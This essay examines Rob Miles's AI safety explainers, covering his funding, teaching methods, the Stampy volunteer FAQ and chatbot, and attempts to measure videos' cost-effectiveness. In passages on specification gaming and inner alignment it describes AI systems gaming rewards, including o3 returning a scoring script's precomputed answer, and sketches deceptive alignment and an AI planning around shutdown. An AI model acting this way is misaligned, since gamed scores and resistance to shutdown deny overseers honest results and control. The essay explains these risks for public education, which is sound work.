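# Rob Miles's YouTube explainers as a model for AI safety public communication

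## Rob Miles's work and his choice of medium and funding

Rob Miles is a British science communicator who explains AI safety on YouTube. AI safety is research into how AI systems could cause serious harm, above all by pursuing goals that people did not intend, and how to prevent it. In *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Miles described the field as the technical work that would let someone explain convincingly why our AI systems are safe. He did not think anyone could do that yet.

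Most of his videos are explainers that each teach one idea to viewers who lack the background to read the research. They appear on Computerphile, a YouTube channel where computer scientists talk about their subject; on his own channel, Robert Miles AI Safety; and on Rational Animations, an animation channel for which he reads the narration. When a new AI safety group in Cambridge invited him to speak at its launch, the notice in the University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI* introduced him by citing Computerphile and his own channel. He also started Stampy, a project in which volunteers answer viewers' questions.

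Miles is an obvious model for new communicators because he found a large audience for technical material. They can copy some of what worked for him, such as his choice of medium and funding, but he also benefited from timing and a very good introduction.

### How he found an audience

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. As an undergraduate he came to believe that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can act across a very wide range of problems, would probably arrive in his lifetime and would go badly by default. He told Liron Shapira, host of the interview show Doom Debates, that he started a PhD to train as a researcher so he could work on the problem. His doctoral work was in AI but did not involve neural networks.

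While he was a student, Miles began to appear on Computerphile, where he talked about AI safety. By his account, this was more naive than strategic. He found the subject enormously interesting and almost nobody was discussing it in public, so he did. Academic computer scientists rarely discussed it at the time. Users of the online forum LessWrong discussed it at length, but in a form that few outsiders would read.

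In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Shapira says Miles left his PhD in 2011 to concentrate on communication. The year is uncertain, because Computerphile only launched in 2013, and Miles remembers the idea of explaining things for a living coming to him very gradually, after the Computerphile videos had done well.

Miles thought he might be good at explaining technical ideas because he noticed that other people who did it kept making mistakes that seemed to him unnecessary. Someone had once told him that being good at something feels like watching everyone else be inexplicably bad at it.

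When Miles launched his own channel, he mentioned it on Computerphile. He recalls having about 1,000 subscribers before the channel had 1,000 total views, which means many people subscribed without watching anything, as they already knew what they would get. Miles told Shapira that this made starting the channel "not a risk at all", and that channels do not normally grow this way.

I would not expect a newcomer to repeat that.

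A communicator without a host channel has to find the first thousand subscribers one video at a time, and AI safety is no longer an obscure subject. Other communicators can still copy the order in which Miles did things. He tested himself in front of someone else's audience, saw that people liked it, and only then started his own channel.

In November 2023, when Soroush Pour recorded the AGI Show episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, Miles's channel had 145,000 subscribers and its most popular video had about 600,000 views. Those numbers are three years old, and the channel page has current ones. In 2021, Greenberg had spoken of technical videos with close to a million views, more than any video on Miles's own channel had reached by late 2023. He was probably thinking of the Computerphile videos, which by Miles's own tally account for most of the time people have spent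 watching him on AI.

Besides making YouTube videos, in 2021 Miles ran the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, which presented summaries of each week's research. He also helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute communicate their work. More recently, his subject matter has shifted, and he has become "small p political". He told Shapira that technical questions still interest him most but may no longer be the most useful topic, because so much now depends on what people decide to do. The videos he feels motivated to make are often replies to bad arguments he keeps hearing.

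### Three ways of making a video

For a Computerphile video, Miles brings an idea and explains it to an interviewer, and the channel handles filming, editing and publication. This format requires the least production work from him, and it can be fast. According to Lethal Intelligence's *Curb your AI safety*, he was on Computerphile within days of GPT-4's release in early 2023, talking about his fear of an arms race between AI developers.

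Miles scripts the videos on his own channel. He told Shapira that interviews make him nervous because he is much less coherent when he cannot write and edit his words first and then cut the footage tightly. Scripted solo video gives him that control, though it is also the slowest way for one person to work. He nevertheless became known through a conversation, so others who get nervous in interviews should probably not rule them out, especially if an editor will work on the footage before it is published.

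Rational Animations divides the work much further. Its founder, who posts under the name Writer, started the channel with his girlfriend in 2021. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, Writer said he wrote the scripts, set the channel's direction, promoted it and talked to subscribers, which was everything except animation and graphics. He had narrated the first videos himself and planned to hand that task to someone else. Miles narrated an early video about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

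Two later videos identify him in their scripts. *Specification Gaming: How AI Can Turn Your Wishes Against You*, which Writer posted on 1 December 2023, is about AI systems that satisfy the literal wording of an objective without doing what their designers wanted. The narrator recommends a video of examples by Robert Miles and adds that he is Miles. The second video, from January 2024, tells how a coding error at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 to produce sexually explicit text. Jai wrote the script, and *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* includes Writer's explanation that Writer substantially reworked it. The narrator of this video points viewers to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a series on Miles's channel.

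Miles very likely narrated most of the others too. In *electroswing's Shortform*, electroswing wanted the channel to hide or remake "the old videos without Rob Miles as narrator", which implies that he narrates the newer ones. Those include *That Alien Message* (2024), which Arthur Frost adapted from a story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Frost and Miotti's *RA x ControlAI video* (2025), on what happens if AI keeps getting smarter. The posts that accompany these two credit the scripts but don't name the narrator, so his narration of them is an inference.

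The arrangement lets Miles contribute to far more elaborate videos than he could make alone, without having to write them. But viewers may take his narration as a guarantee that the script is sound. When the longtermism video came out, one commenter was reassured that Miles had narrated it, reasoning that at least one outside person with good judgement must have looked at the script. A narrator in this position needs to review scripts critically and be willing to turn one down.

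Having a team does not necessarily make production fast, either. electroswing counted eight Rational Animations videos in a year. In January 2025, Writer published an apology along with a new video, explaining that the channel had wanted to make more technical AI safety videos in 2024 but had made only four videos on AI safety in total, largely because production was slow.

### Why YouTube

Miles argues for YouTube by pointing out that people often misstate where they got their ideas, which he admits to doing himself. In conversation, they cite a book for an argument when they only read a summary or a blog post, or watched a video. They name the most prestigious source they think they can get away with. Anyone who judges the influence of different media by what people cite will therefore overrate books and papers and underrate video. Researchers who want to be taken seriously make that mistake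 and avoid YouTube, which leaves the opportunity to anyone willing to accept what Miles calls "a bit of a status hit".

Greenberg said a very successful author had told him that most people who buy his books read only a little, perhaps find a summary, and then discuss the book at dinner parties.

The argument is plausible but rests on anecdote, since neither man had measured how often people learn an idea from a video and credit a book. Even if video has more influence than people admit, that wouldn't show a funder that viewers understand or remember what they watched, or that the next explainer will find an audience. The argument does support the narrower advice to discount a medium's low prestige when deciding where to publish.

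Miles's second claim, which is easier to check against his own record, is that communicators overestimate how much they have to simplify and that there is real demand for detailed explanation. Greenberg admitted that the view counts of the technical videos contradicted his model of what people will watch. Miles was not surprised. He said AI safety combines the large questions of philosophy, such as what intelligence is and what we actually want, with enormous stakes and a deadline that may fall within our lifetimes. If he is right, the subject accounts for part of his viewership, and someone who explains a drier topic at the same depth should expect fewer viewers.

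He also acknowledged that people watched and enjoyed a video on YouTube, then went on with their lives because there was no obvious next step. That worry led him to set up a Discord server, an online chat community, where Stampy began.

### Why patronage

Most YouTube channels that earn money earn it from advertising. Miles objects that because advertisers pay for attention, a creator's income depends almost entirely on views, and accuracy and depth suffer wherever they compete with views. He sees the same problem in television, where commercial channels have had little reason to make good science programmes, while the BBC in Britain and PBS in the United States, which have other sources of money, can make much better ones. The script on specification gaming that he read for Rational Animations applies the idea to the channel itself, with the example that paying a bot farm would raise the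 view count without teaching anyone anything.

His alternative is patronage. He paid for his earliest videos himself and, as he remembers it, began asking for grants in about 2018. By 2021 his support came from Patreon, where fans make regular payments to creators, and from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks to humanity's future. He told Clearer Thinking that YouTube was not a source of income for him and that he treated it as free video hosting. He contrasted Patreon, where many people can each pay a little, with the older patronage of art, in which artists depended on a few rich patrons.

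This protects his income from YouTube's preferences, but not his reach. Miles says YouTube favors very regular uploads and gives much less weight to quality. A creator with outside funding can ignore that and still pay the rent, but YouTube may show the videos to fewer people. Computerphile, and later Rational Animations, helped send viewers to Miles. A grant-funded creator without such partners would have more trouble reaching an audience.

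Patrons also have their own aims, which Miles did not raise with Greenberg. A fund that exists to reduce catastrophic risk will want videos about catastrophic risk. The *RA x ControlAI video* shows how close such a relationship can become. ControlAI campaigns for governments to act on the danger of human extinction from AI. Andrea Miotti worked with Frost on the script, which adapts key points from a text called The Compendium, and ControlAI gave several rounds of extensive feedback. Rational Animations disclosed all this, and none of it is improper. But a communicator who gives up advertising for patrons takes on different incentives, and should tell viewers who is paying for the videos or helping to write them.

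Miles does concede that his output suffers. He said in 2021 that he ran his channel "pretty poorly". He wants each video to be the best on its subject, because if he would recommend somebody else's instead, he sees no reason to make his own. So he works slowly, often abandons videos partway through, and publishes on what he called a very sporadic schedule. He blames perfectionism for this. Patronage lets him keep working this way, whereas an advertising-funded creator who did the same would soon run short of money and have to lower the standard or stop. But a funder can't tell from a long silence whether a creator is improving a good video or has just abandoned one. Funders who support this kind of work should probably pay for a period of work and ask for occasional drafts, rather than fix a number of uploads.

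## Writing an explainer: accuracy, examples, humour and tone

Miles starts by choosing a subject on which his video could be the best available. When he described this standard on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg added that a video can be the best for one audience even if researchers would be better off reading the paper. That makes the standard less daunting for a newcomer, who only has to find an audience that existing videos serve badly.

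### From idea to script

Miles simplifies his subjects heavily, but he told Shapira that he can't bring himself to say a false sentence in a video. He said the core concepts of AI safety are not complicated and that simplifying them never requires saying anything false.

His answer on Clearer Thinking to a common question shows how this works. People often ask why we couldn't just switch off an AI system that misbehaves. Miles began with AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go far better than any human. AlphaGo can reason only about the Go board, so a person who plays against it will lose only a game. If its goal turns out to be wrong, engineers can turn it off and change the goal. Miles then changed one condition and supposed that the system could reason about the whole world. It could then plan around being turned off, as AlphaGo plans around an opponent's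 move.

The listener has accepted most of the argument before it becomes alarming. Miles also kept it accurate by stating earlier that he was talking about systems that are "sort of agent-like", meaning that they choose actions to achieve goals. A listener can easily forget that condition. The main weakness of his rule is that it applies to individual sentences, and viewers can still combine true sentences into a false belief.

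Miles credits his skill to repetition. He used to spend a lot of time on Reddit forums where people ask about science and computing, including one for explanations simple enough for a five-year-old. He thinks there may be no substitute for explaining things many times and seeing where people get bored, where they get lost and what they ask. Newcomers can copy this at almost no cost, though they should also explain things in person, because bored forum readers leave without saying so.

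Knowing the likely questions lets Miles answer them in advance. He has heard the argument that we should discount worries about AI because the people who hold them belong to a community with biased habits of thought. Miles concedes that this matters if you are relying on their judgement, as you rely on a doctor's. But if you are standing in sunshine and the world's most optimistic man tells you the weather is lovely, his bias is no reason to doubt what you can see. Miles wants people to look at the arguments about AI for themselves in the same way.

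The reply is funny and memorable, and it concedes what is right in the objection before answering the rest. But it also makes the evidence seem easier to judge than it is, because anyone can check the weather, while most viewers have to trust somebody about what future AI systems will do.

The last step is to write the script and cut it tightly. Miles admires the essayist Paul Graham for publishing three-paragraph pieces that present only one concept. He has also argued that a conversational style is quicker to write than slightly formal prose. He concedes that really polished writing takes more work, but he thinks many writers could be less boring with less effort.

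### Specification gaming: the wish and the Lego block

The video on specification gaming that Miles narrated for Rational Animations introduces the idea with a story about the outcome pump, an imaginary device that changes the probability of events. Your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you wish for her to end up as far from it as possible. The device makes the building explode, which sends her far away.

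A viewer who gets the grim joke has understood specification gaming. Rational Animations' *Specification gaming* (2023) turns to real machine learning systems and the related technical terms only after the joke, so viewers already have an example to connect the terms to. One of these terms is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

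The outcome pump responds to a sentence, but many of the systems in this literature never received one. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more of it. The story is therefore misleading in one respect, because a viewer might conclude that the remedy is to word wishes more carefully.

*Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, illustrates the difference with an example. Researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the agent was not touching the block. When the blocks are stacked correctly, that face is one block's height above the table. The agent instead flipped the red block over without using the blue one, so that the bottom face pointed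 upwards at about the same height. By the time of the article, the DeepMind researchers had collected around 60 such cases.

The Lego example is less dramatic than the fire, but nothing in it suggests malice or stupidity. The agent had access only to the reward number, not to what the researchers meant. An explainer that opens with a story about a wish should follow it quickly with a case like this.

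Humour has a similar benefit in Miles's early Computerphile example of a machine that collects stamps. Stamp collecting sounds harmless, so if the machine becomes dangerous, viewers have to look for the cause in how it pursues its goal and can't assume it is evil like the robots in films.

### Mesa-optimizers and inner alignment

Specification gaming begins with a flawed objective. Miles's 2021 video *The OTHER AI Alignment Problem* explains what can go wrong even when the objective is right. It is based on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which is much harder to explain in plain words because it involves one optimizer producing another.

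An optimizer, in this sense, searches through possibilities and selects those that do well by some standard. In machine learning, the base optimizer is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its score in training. The resulting model might itself work by searching for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer and its goal the mesa-objective.

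Things can then go wrong in two places. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger described outer alignment as the problem of matching the training objective to what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of matching the model's own objective to the training objective. The Lego researchers had an outer alignment problem, but a team with a perfect reward could still have an inner alignment problem.

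Miles explains this with evolution, as most popularizers do. Natural selection favoured whatever led animals to leave more descendants. It eventually produced humans, who make plans, pursue their own goals and often use contraception to have fewer children. Rational Animations used the same comparison in its later video on goal misgeneralization. It then discussed a simple AI system, followed by deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal.

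Evolution is a good example because every viewer already knows how it turned out, but it has two less obvious problems. First, nobody designed evolution or gave it a purpose, so its "goal" is a figure of speech, while an AI developer does intend something. Second, we know that humans make plans, so using the example means assuming that the learned system is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues treated that as an open question. They asked under what circumstances a learned algorithm will be an optimizer before asking what its objective would be. A writer who uses evolution needs to say separately that a trained model may not be an optimizer.

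The vocabulary is another obstacle, and writers on this topic tend to joke about it. "Mesa" is supposed to be the opposite of "meta", so if going meta means going up a level, going mesa means going down one. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), which explains an incomprehensible meme, gives this definition with an apology that nobody has ever used the expression. Miles called a follow-up video *Deceptive Misaligned Mesa-Optimisers? It's More Likely Than You Think*, after an old internet advertisement. Viewers can tell from the joke that the phrase is ridiculous, so they are probably less likely to feel stupid for not knowing it.

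Miles's video apparently left room for a better written explainer. *Mesa-optimization*, a post that promises an explanation for ten-year-olds, calls the video excellent but finds the existing written accounts too hard for a broad audience.

### Were they right?

In his first mesa-optimizer video, Miles explained a worry that was then theoretical. Later in 2021 he published *We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment*, about experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

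The clearest experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns the reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the failure became less common.

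The same pattern appeared in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in one corner during training still went to that corner after the cheese was moved.

This is goal misgeneralization. The agent kept its skills in the new situation but did not pursue the intended goal. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured the goal the researchers had in mind.

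An obvious objection is that the researchers chose their objective badly. If they wanted an agent that looks for cheese, they should not have put the cheese in the same corner every time. On this view, the mazes are an example of careless specification, and Miles was wrong to present them as inner misalignment.

One way to check is to ask what reward the agent would have received in the new situation. The Lego agent scored well by the researchers' measure when it flipped the block, so the measure was at fault. The CoinRun agent earned nothing when it ran past the coin, so the reward was still correct in the new situation, and the agent had learned something else. The objection works only if "objective" covers the choice of training levels as well as the reward. Someone can define it that way, but then almost any failure in a new situation counts as a bad objective, and the distinction Miles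 was trying to teach disappears.

A narrower criticism, made on the Alignment Forum page for *Formal inner alignment prospectus*, is harder to answer. It is that most apparent inner alignment failures are either outer alignment failures or generalization failures that have nothing specifically to do with mesa-optimizers. CoinRun fits the description of a generalization failure well. The experiment showed how the agent behaved, but not that it was searching internally for ways to reach a goal. Learned reactions that tend to move the agent to the right would produce the same run. Langosco and colleagues wisely chose a term that describes only behaviour.

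Miles was right that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, at least in the everyday sense of "goal". The phrase "Real Inner Misalignment" in his title implies more than that, because in the 2019 paper inner alignment is a problem about mesa-optimizers. A more accurate title would have attracted fewer viewers, but a writer who won't say anything false in the script should hold the title to the same standard.

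### Old examples and language models

These explanations are all about agents that pursue goals in games or small physical tasks. Most viewers now know AI as language models, which first learn by predicting text. Predicting text doesn't give a model an obvious goal in the world, so a viewer may reasonably wonder what a Lego block or a coin has to do with a chatbot.

Specification gaming is still a good example, because developers went on to train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had gamed its score in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference probably arose because models could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to write a faster program but instead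 found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed.

The picture of a literal-minded wish machine fits current models less well. METR also asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour matched what users intended, and its answer was no. The Lego agent had no representation of the researchers' intentions, but a modern language model can often describe such intentions accurately and still game the task. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 comparison to a student who copies homework to get a good mark now fits better.

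CoinRun remains useful because anyone can see whether the agent heads for the coin or the end of the level. Nobody can observe a language model's goals this directly, if it has stable goals at all. An explainer can use the game to show that this kind of failure is possible, but it needs other evidence to say how often language models fail in this way. Writer acknowledged part of this problem in January 2025, when he described the papers behind two of Rational Animations' recent videos as older but still relevant.

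### Calm or alarm

Miles delivers all this quietly, and Shapira thinks that is a mistake. In their August 2025 conversation, Shapira complained of a "missing mood", in that people discuss possible human extinction in the tone of an academic conference. A calm speaker may persuade listeners that nothing urgent is happening. Shapira compared the situation to an emergency landing on water, when he believes flight attendants are trained to yell.

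Miles replied that he would not have his present position if he had screamed from the beginning. People can dismiss someone who screams more easily than someone who calmly lays out the facts, he said, and many of his listeners would have stopped listening. He compared himself to the captain of a sinking ship, which he admitted was conceited, and asked whether passengers would refuse to get into the lifeboats because he wasn't crying.

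He does not want everyone to be calm, though. He thinks different people respond to different approaches, and he would like more people to make noise, so that he can agree with them when they are accurate and disagree when they exaggerate. He also accused many people in the field of "tremendous cowardice" for hiding what they believe to be taken seriously.

That accusation distinguishes two things that Shapira's complaint conflates. A speaker can say quietly that AI may kill everyone, or use a quiet manner to avoid saying it, and only the second is cowardly. Miles's defence of his own tone is plausible, but his experience can't settle the matter because his audience is people who liked a calm explanation enough to stay. He can't observe how many others would have paid attention to a louder one.

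Miles also said that to explain why AI could be an extinction risk, you first have to convince people that it could become extremely powerful. He said some of them stop listening at that point, get excited and try to make it happen sooner. A script, whatever its tone, should therefore not leave the danger until the end. The AlphaGo explanation handles this well because the change that makes the system more powerful also makes it hard to switch off.

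Accuracy becomes harder to maintain as Miles moves from technical questions to what people should do. He told Shapira that "Pause AI", the name of a protest movement, feels like an oversimplification to him, and joked that his own protest sign would be mostly footnote. He does not want to pause most AI, but he would stop progress towards superintelligence if an enforceable treaty with clear conditions for resuming were available.

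Yet Miles defended the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly because it is ambiguous. This is a generous standard, since most people will read the title as a flat prediction, and Miles himself puts the chance of catastrophe anywhere from 10% to 90%.

The subject matter had begun to widen well before 2025. Miles gave a long interview to Michaël Trazzi's podcast The Inside View in August 2022, and they discussed YouTube for about 26 minutes, avoiding doom for 33 and regulation for almost 15, according to the outline in Trazzi (2024). When Miles spoke to Shapira, his latest video encouraged viewers to pursue careers in technical AI safety and mentioned the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

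Shapira objected that safety staff make these companies look responsible while they race ahead. Miles asked whether everyone who understands the danger should really stay out of positions where they could affect what happens. Neither could settle this by describing an experiment, as Miles might with a question about CoinRun. Career advice depends on guesses about how companies will behave, so a communicator who offers it should tell viewers which parts are guesses and what the other side thinks.

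## Answering viewers' questions: Stampy and AISafety.info

By 2021, viewers were leaving more questions under Miles's videos than he had time to answer well. They couldn't easily help each other either, because conversations are hard to follow in YouTube's comments.

Miles had set up a Discord server to give viewers a next step, and it also helped with this. When he described it to Clearer Thinking that May, it was open only to his Patreon supporters, and about a hundred had joined. They mostly answered other viewers' questions, but they also recommended reading to one another, and some had split off to start projects together.

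### Stamps and scores

Miles built a bot for this and named it Stampy, after the stamp-collecting machine in his Computerphile video. Every few hours, the bot copied a question from the YouTube comments into a Discord channel. Members discussed it, and when they agreed on an answer, one of them told the bot to post it. Once enough members had reacted to the draft with a stamp emoji, the bot posted it as a reply on YouTube.

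The replies were semi-official, so Miles wanted some assurance that they were good. He weighted each stamp by its giver's score, which depended on the stamps that person's own replies had received. Simply counting stamps would have given a newcomer's opinion as much weight as that of someone who had written many good answers.

Everyone's score depends on everyone else's, but a computer can solve for all the scores at once. Miles fixed his own score at 1, and his software treated the others as unknowns in a set of linear equations. Greenberg compared the system to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking websites, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a site that important sites link to.

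A small example shows how this works. The numbers are an illustration, not Stampy's real settings. Suppose each member passes on half of their score, divided among the people whose replies they stamp. Miles gives three quarters of his stamps to Alice and one quarter to Bob. Alice and Bob each give half of their stamps to the other and half to Miles, whose score can't change. Their scores, A and B, are then:

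A = 0.5 × (0.75 + 0.5B)

B = 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.5A)

Alice's score is about 0.43 and Bob's is about 0.23. If a reply needs stamps worth 0.6, neither can send one alone, but together they can. Nearly half of Bob's score comes from Alice, so he can get credit for good work even when Miles hasn't read most of it.

Alice and Bob could try to cheat by stamping only each other. That would raise their scores to about 0.58 and 0.42, both still below 0.6. Under these rules, all the members combined can never outweigh Miles, because everyone passes on only half of what they have. Two strangers with no stamps from anyone Miles trusts would both score zero, however often they stamped each other.

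Miles wasn't sure he needed to fix his own score, but in this example he does, because otherwise the only solution is zero for everybody. He could have ranked members purely against one another, but then a close-knit group might have set the standard, and he wanted to set it himself because it was his channel.

The system's main weakness is that stamps measure approval. If Miles and the members he trusts share a mistaken belief, a reply that repeats it will pass easily. A member can also build a score on beginners' questions and then use it to approve a technical answer they don't understand. Even a very good reply appears under one comment on one video, where the next person with the same question may never see it.

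### One link for everybody

The volunteers then collected their answers in a public FAQ, also called Stampy. To find more questions, they started monthly threads on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. They invited questions that might seem dumb, told people not to worry about searching for an answer first, and asked readers to think very carefully before downvoting a question. Other communicators could easily copy these threads. Explainers need to find out what people don't know, and people in a technical community often hide it.

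Some of the questions had no agreed answer. One participant asked why researchers talk about aligning AI with human values but ignore those of other animals. Miles replied that a single human is already "a barely coherent mess of conflicting wants and goals", so most of the difficulty exists even with one person. The participant still thought that most of the hard problems would remain, partly because many people would happily use an obedient AI to harm others. An FAQ is badly suited to disputes like this because its format encourages one answer per question, and a newcomer can't tell which answers the field agrees on unless the writer says so.

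The volunteers also heard that the name Stampy would not seem serious enough to serious people, so they made a more professional-looking version called Alignment.Wiki and later moved to aisafety.info. Miles was willing to lose some status by working on YouTube, but this site is meant for people to send to friends and colleagues, who may not know the joke about stamps.

The organisers wanted a single link that would suit complete beginners, sceptics and people looking for a way to help. They argued that a short FAQ usually doesn't include the reader's question, and that readers can't find their question in a long one. Their site therefore began with a few questions and showed related ones as the reader opened each answer. Readers could also search for questions by meaning and request answers that nobody had written yet.

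### Paying people to write

Volunteers alone did not produce enough finished answers, so in early 2023 the project began paying for distillation, which means rewriting research to make it shorter and easier to understand. The first AI Safety Info fellowship offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work. Applicants had to write or edit answers for the site and give feedback to other writers. The organisers judged the feedback partly by stamps, using a version of the scoring system they called EigenKarma.

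In 2021 stamps determined whether a reply was sent, but now they could help someone get a job. Goodhart's law applies because applicants had a reason to seek stamps as well as to be useful. The organisers reduced this risk by also considering the quality of each applicant's writing and their other contributions to the project.

For the second fellowship, from July to October 2023, AISafety.info selected people mainly through a three-day writing event with Apart Research, an AI safety research group. The best four entries won between $100 and $1,000, and one serious entry chosen at random won $200. I think this selection method is the best part of the project to copy, because the organisers could see how candidates wrote and worked with others, and the site got new articles whoever they hired. Asking for three days is also more reasonable than asking for weeks of unpaid work, which favours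 applicants with savings and free time.

By October 2023, the site had 280 live answers and hundreds of drafts. The team announced this in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* and asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to look for mistakes before a full launch on Miles's YouTube channel. Factual and logical errors came first on their list, especially ones that were not obvious. Each answer had a button that opened its Google document, where anyone could leave a comment for the editors.

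At least some criticism led to changes. Algon, a member of the team, removed a claim about self-driving cars after a forum user disputed it, and decided to investigate before putting it back. Algon had relied mostly on statistics and anecdotes about the robotaxi company Waymo, and did not want to insist on a point that experts contest. When another reader objected that an article presented Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, as a source of expert predictions, Algon agreed to reword it.

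These corrections are small, but they show an advantage of written answers over videos, which are hard to change after people have watched them. The method still depends on a knowledgeable reader noticing the error and reporting it. Copies of an answer can also go out of date. Algon promised to correct the forum's version of the self-driving article but said the team would not keep updating such copies.

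Readers of these two forums are good at finding technical mistakes. They are less likely to notice assumptions most of them share, or sentences that would confuse a beginner. The team recognised part of this danger in its 2023 funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*. The application warned that common views in AI safety might be wrong, and that the site might convince people that AI will be powerful but not that it is hard to align.

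### The chatbot

Even several hundred answers can't cover every question, so the team also worked on a chatbot. A slide deck from April 2023, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot*, quoted an outside offer of $5,000 for a conversational agent that would take people quickly through the usual bad arguments about alignment.

The team described its prototype in *AI Safety Chatbot*. The software collected papers, books and blog posts about alignment and cut them into passages of fixed length. It converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and stored the lists in a database. When a visitor asked a question, the software found the passages closest to it in meaning and gave them to a language model, with instructions to write an answer and cite the sources. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

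Visitors could choose among three levels of difficulty. The software used the same passages for each level and changed only the instructions to the model. It also added short, human-written definitions of jargon.

In the prototype, the language model always wrote the first answer, and visitors saw human-written answers only as suggested follow-up questions. The team later reversed this order. According to *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot shows a matching human-written answer if the site has one, and generates an answer only if it doesn't. This is clearly better for common questions, because editors have already checked the answers. But it leaves the model to answer the unusual questions, which nobody on the team has thought through.

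Citations let visitors check an answer, but visitors will notice a wrong summary only if they open the source and understand it. Cutting documents into passages can also separate a claim from its conditions. If the condition in Miles's argument about switching off an AI system is in a different passage from the conclusion, the model may present the conclusion as true of all AI. The choice of sources also matters, because a library of alignment research will contain more of the field's own arguments than of its critics'.

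AISafety.info warns visitors that its chatbot will sometimes make things up. The warning is honest, but this is a much lower standard of accuracy than Miles sets for his scripts. The original Stampy only delivered replies that people had written and approved, whereas nobody checks the chatbot's answers before visitors read them.

A communicator with a small budget should probably start with human-written answers and add a chatbot only if someone will regularly read its conversations. Viewers can already ask a general-purpose chatbot, so a specialist one is worth paying for only if its sources and checking make its answers more reliable.

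### Visitors and money

Steven Kaas, who led the writing team, reported 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days shortly before the soft launch. He cautioned that the number was a poor guide to the longer term, because the team had barely promoted the site. It also doesn't show how many people came from Miles's videos, read an answer to the end or did anything afterwards. The project set out to give viewers a next step, so it should have measured whether they took it. A link used only in video descriptions, followed by a short survey a few months later, would be an easy way to start.

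The grants that AISafety.info listed in its application went to writing. It had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for a further fellowship. The $100,000 received works out to roughly $360 for each of the 280 live answers. This is only a crude guide to cost, because volunteers wrote some of the answers and the fellows also worked on drafts that were not yet live.

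Lightspeed had not granted a larger request for money to pay developers, so volunteers built the site in their spare time. The soft launch announcement described the interface as needing work and included a call for someone to lead the redesign. Funders who pay for text should check that someone is also paying for the software readers need to find it.

The project later ran short of money. Its fundraising appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, opened with "Stampy is about to die". The team normally spent about $12,000 a month but had cut this to $6,000 by keeping only minimal staff. The team was committed to finishing a video with Miles and an improved chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It asked for $40,000 to make more videos, translate articles and keep writing. This would cover three or four months at roughly the old rate of spending.

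In February 2026, the donation page for Stampy's AI Safety Info showed $375 raised from five supporters. By May the total was $395, enough to cover about two days' spending at the reduced rate. The page still listed a redesign and possibly hiring developers and a chief executive as future plans, much as the 2023 application had.

These figures show that small donors had not rescued Stampy by May. They don't establish whether it is still active in late 2026, because a grant would not appear in the appeal's total. Communicators should check that someone is still correcting the answers before sending viewers there.

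AISafety.com, a separate directory of AI safety resources, gives some idea of what a steadier project costs. Its *About us* page reports one full-time and one part-time salary, many volunteers, and about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Stampy normally spends $144,000 a year, or $72,000 on its reduced budget. The two sites do different work, so these figures don't show which is better value. Running either would be a large expense for a single video maker, who could more sensibly link to a site that somebody else maintains and spend an hour a week answering comments.

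## Judging whether the videos work

Miles had been on YouTube for about a decade when Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). It was the first public attempt they knew of to work out what a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys. They wanted an equivalent of GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and started with YouTube because its numbers are easy to collect.

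### The formula

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM. A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person, and three weights adjust it for quality:

QAVM per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Abramovitch used a script to collect video views and lengths from YouTube, and assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average. For creators who sent their own data, Abramovitch used the real figure instead. The cost includes equipment, editing, staff and the market value of the creator's unpaid time, minus advertising and sponsorship income.

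Qa is the audience weight. A random person from anywhere in the world counts as 1, and people with more influence or at a turning point in their careers count for more. Abramovitch and Chen considered using income, which would put the average American at about 7, but they would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami.

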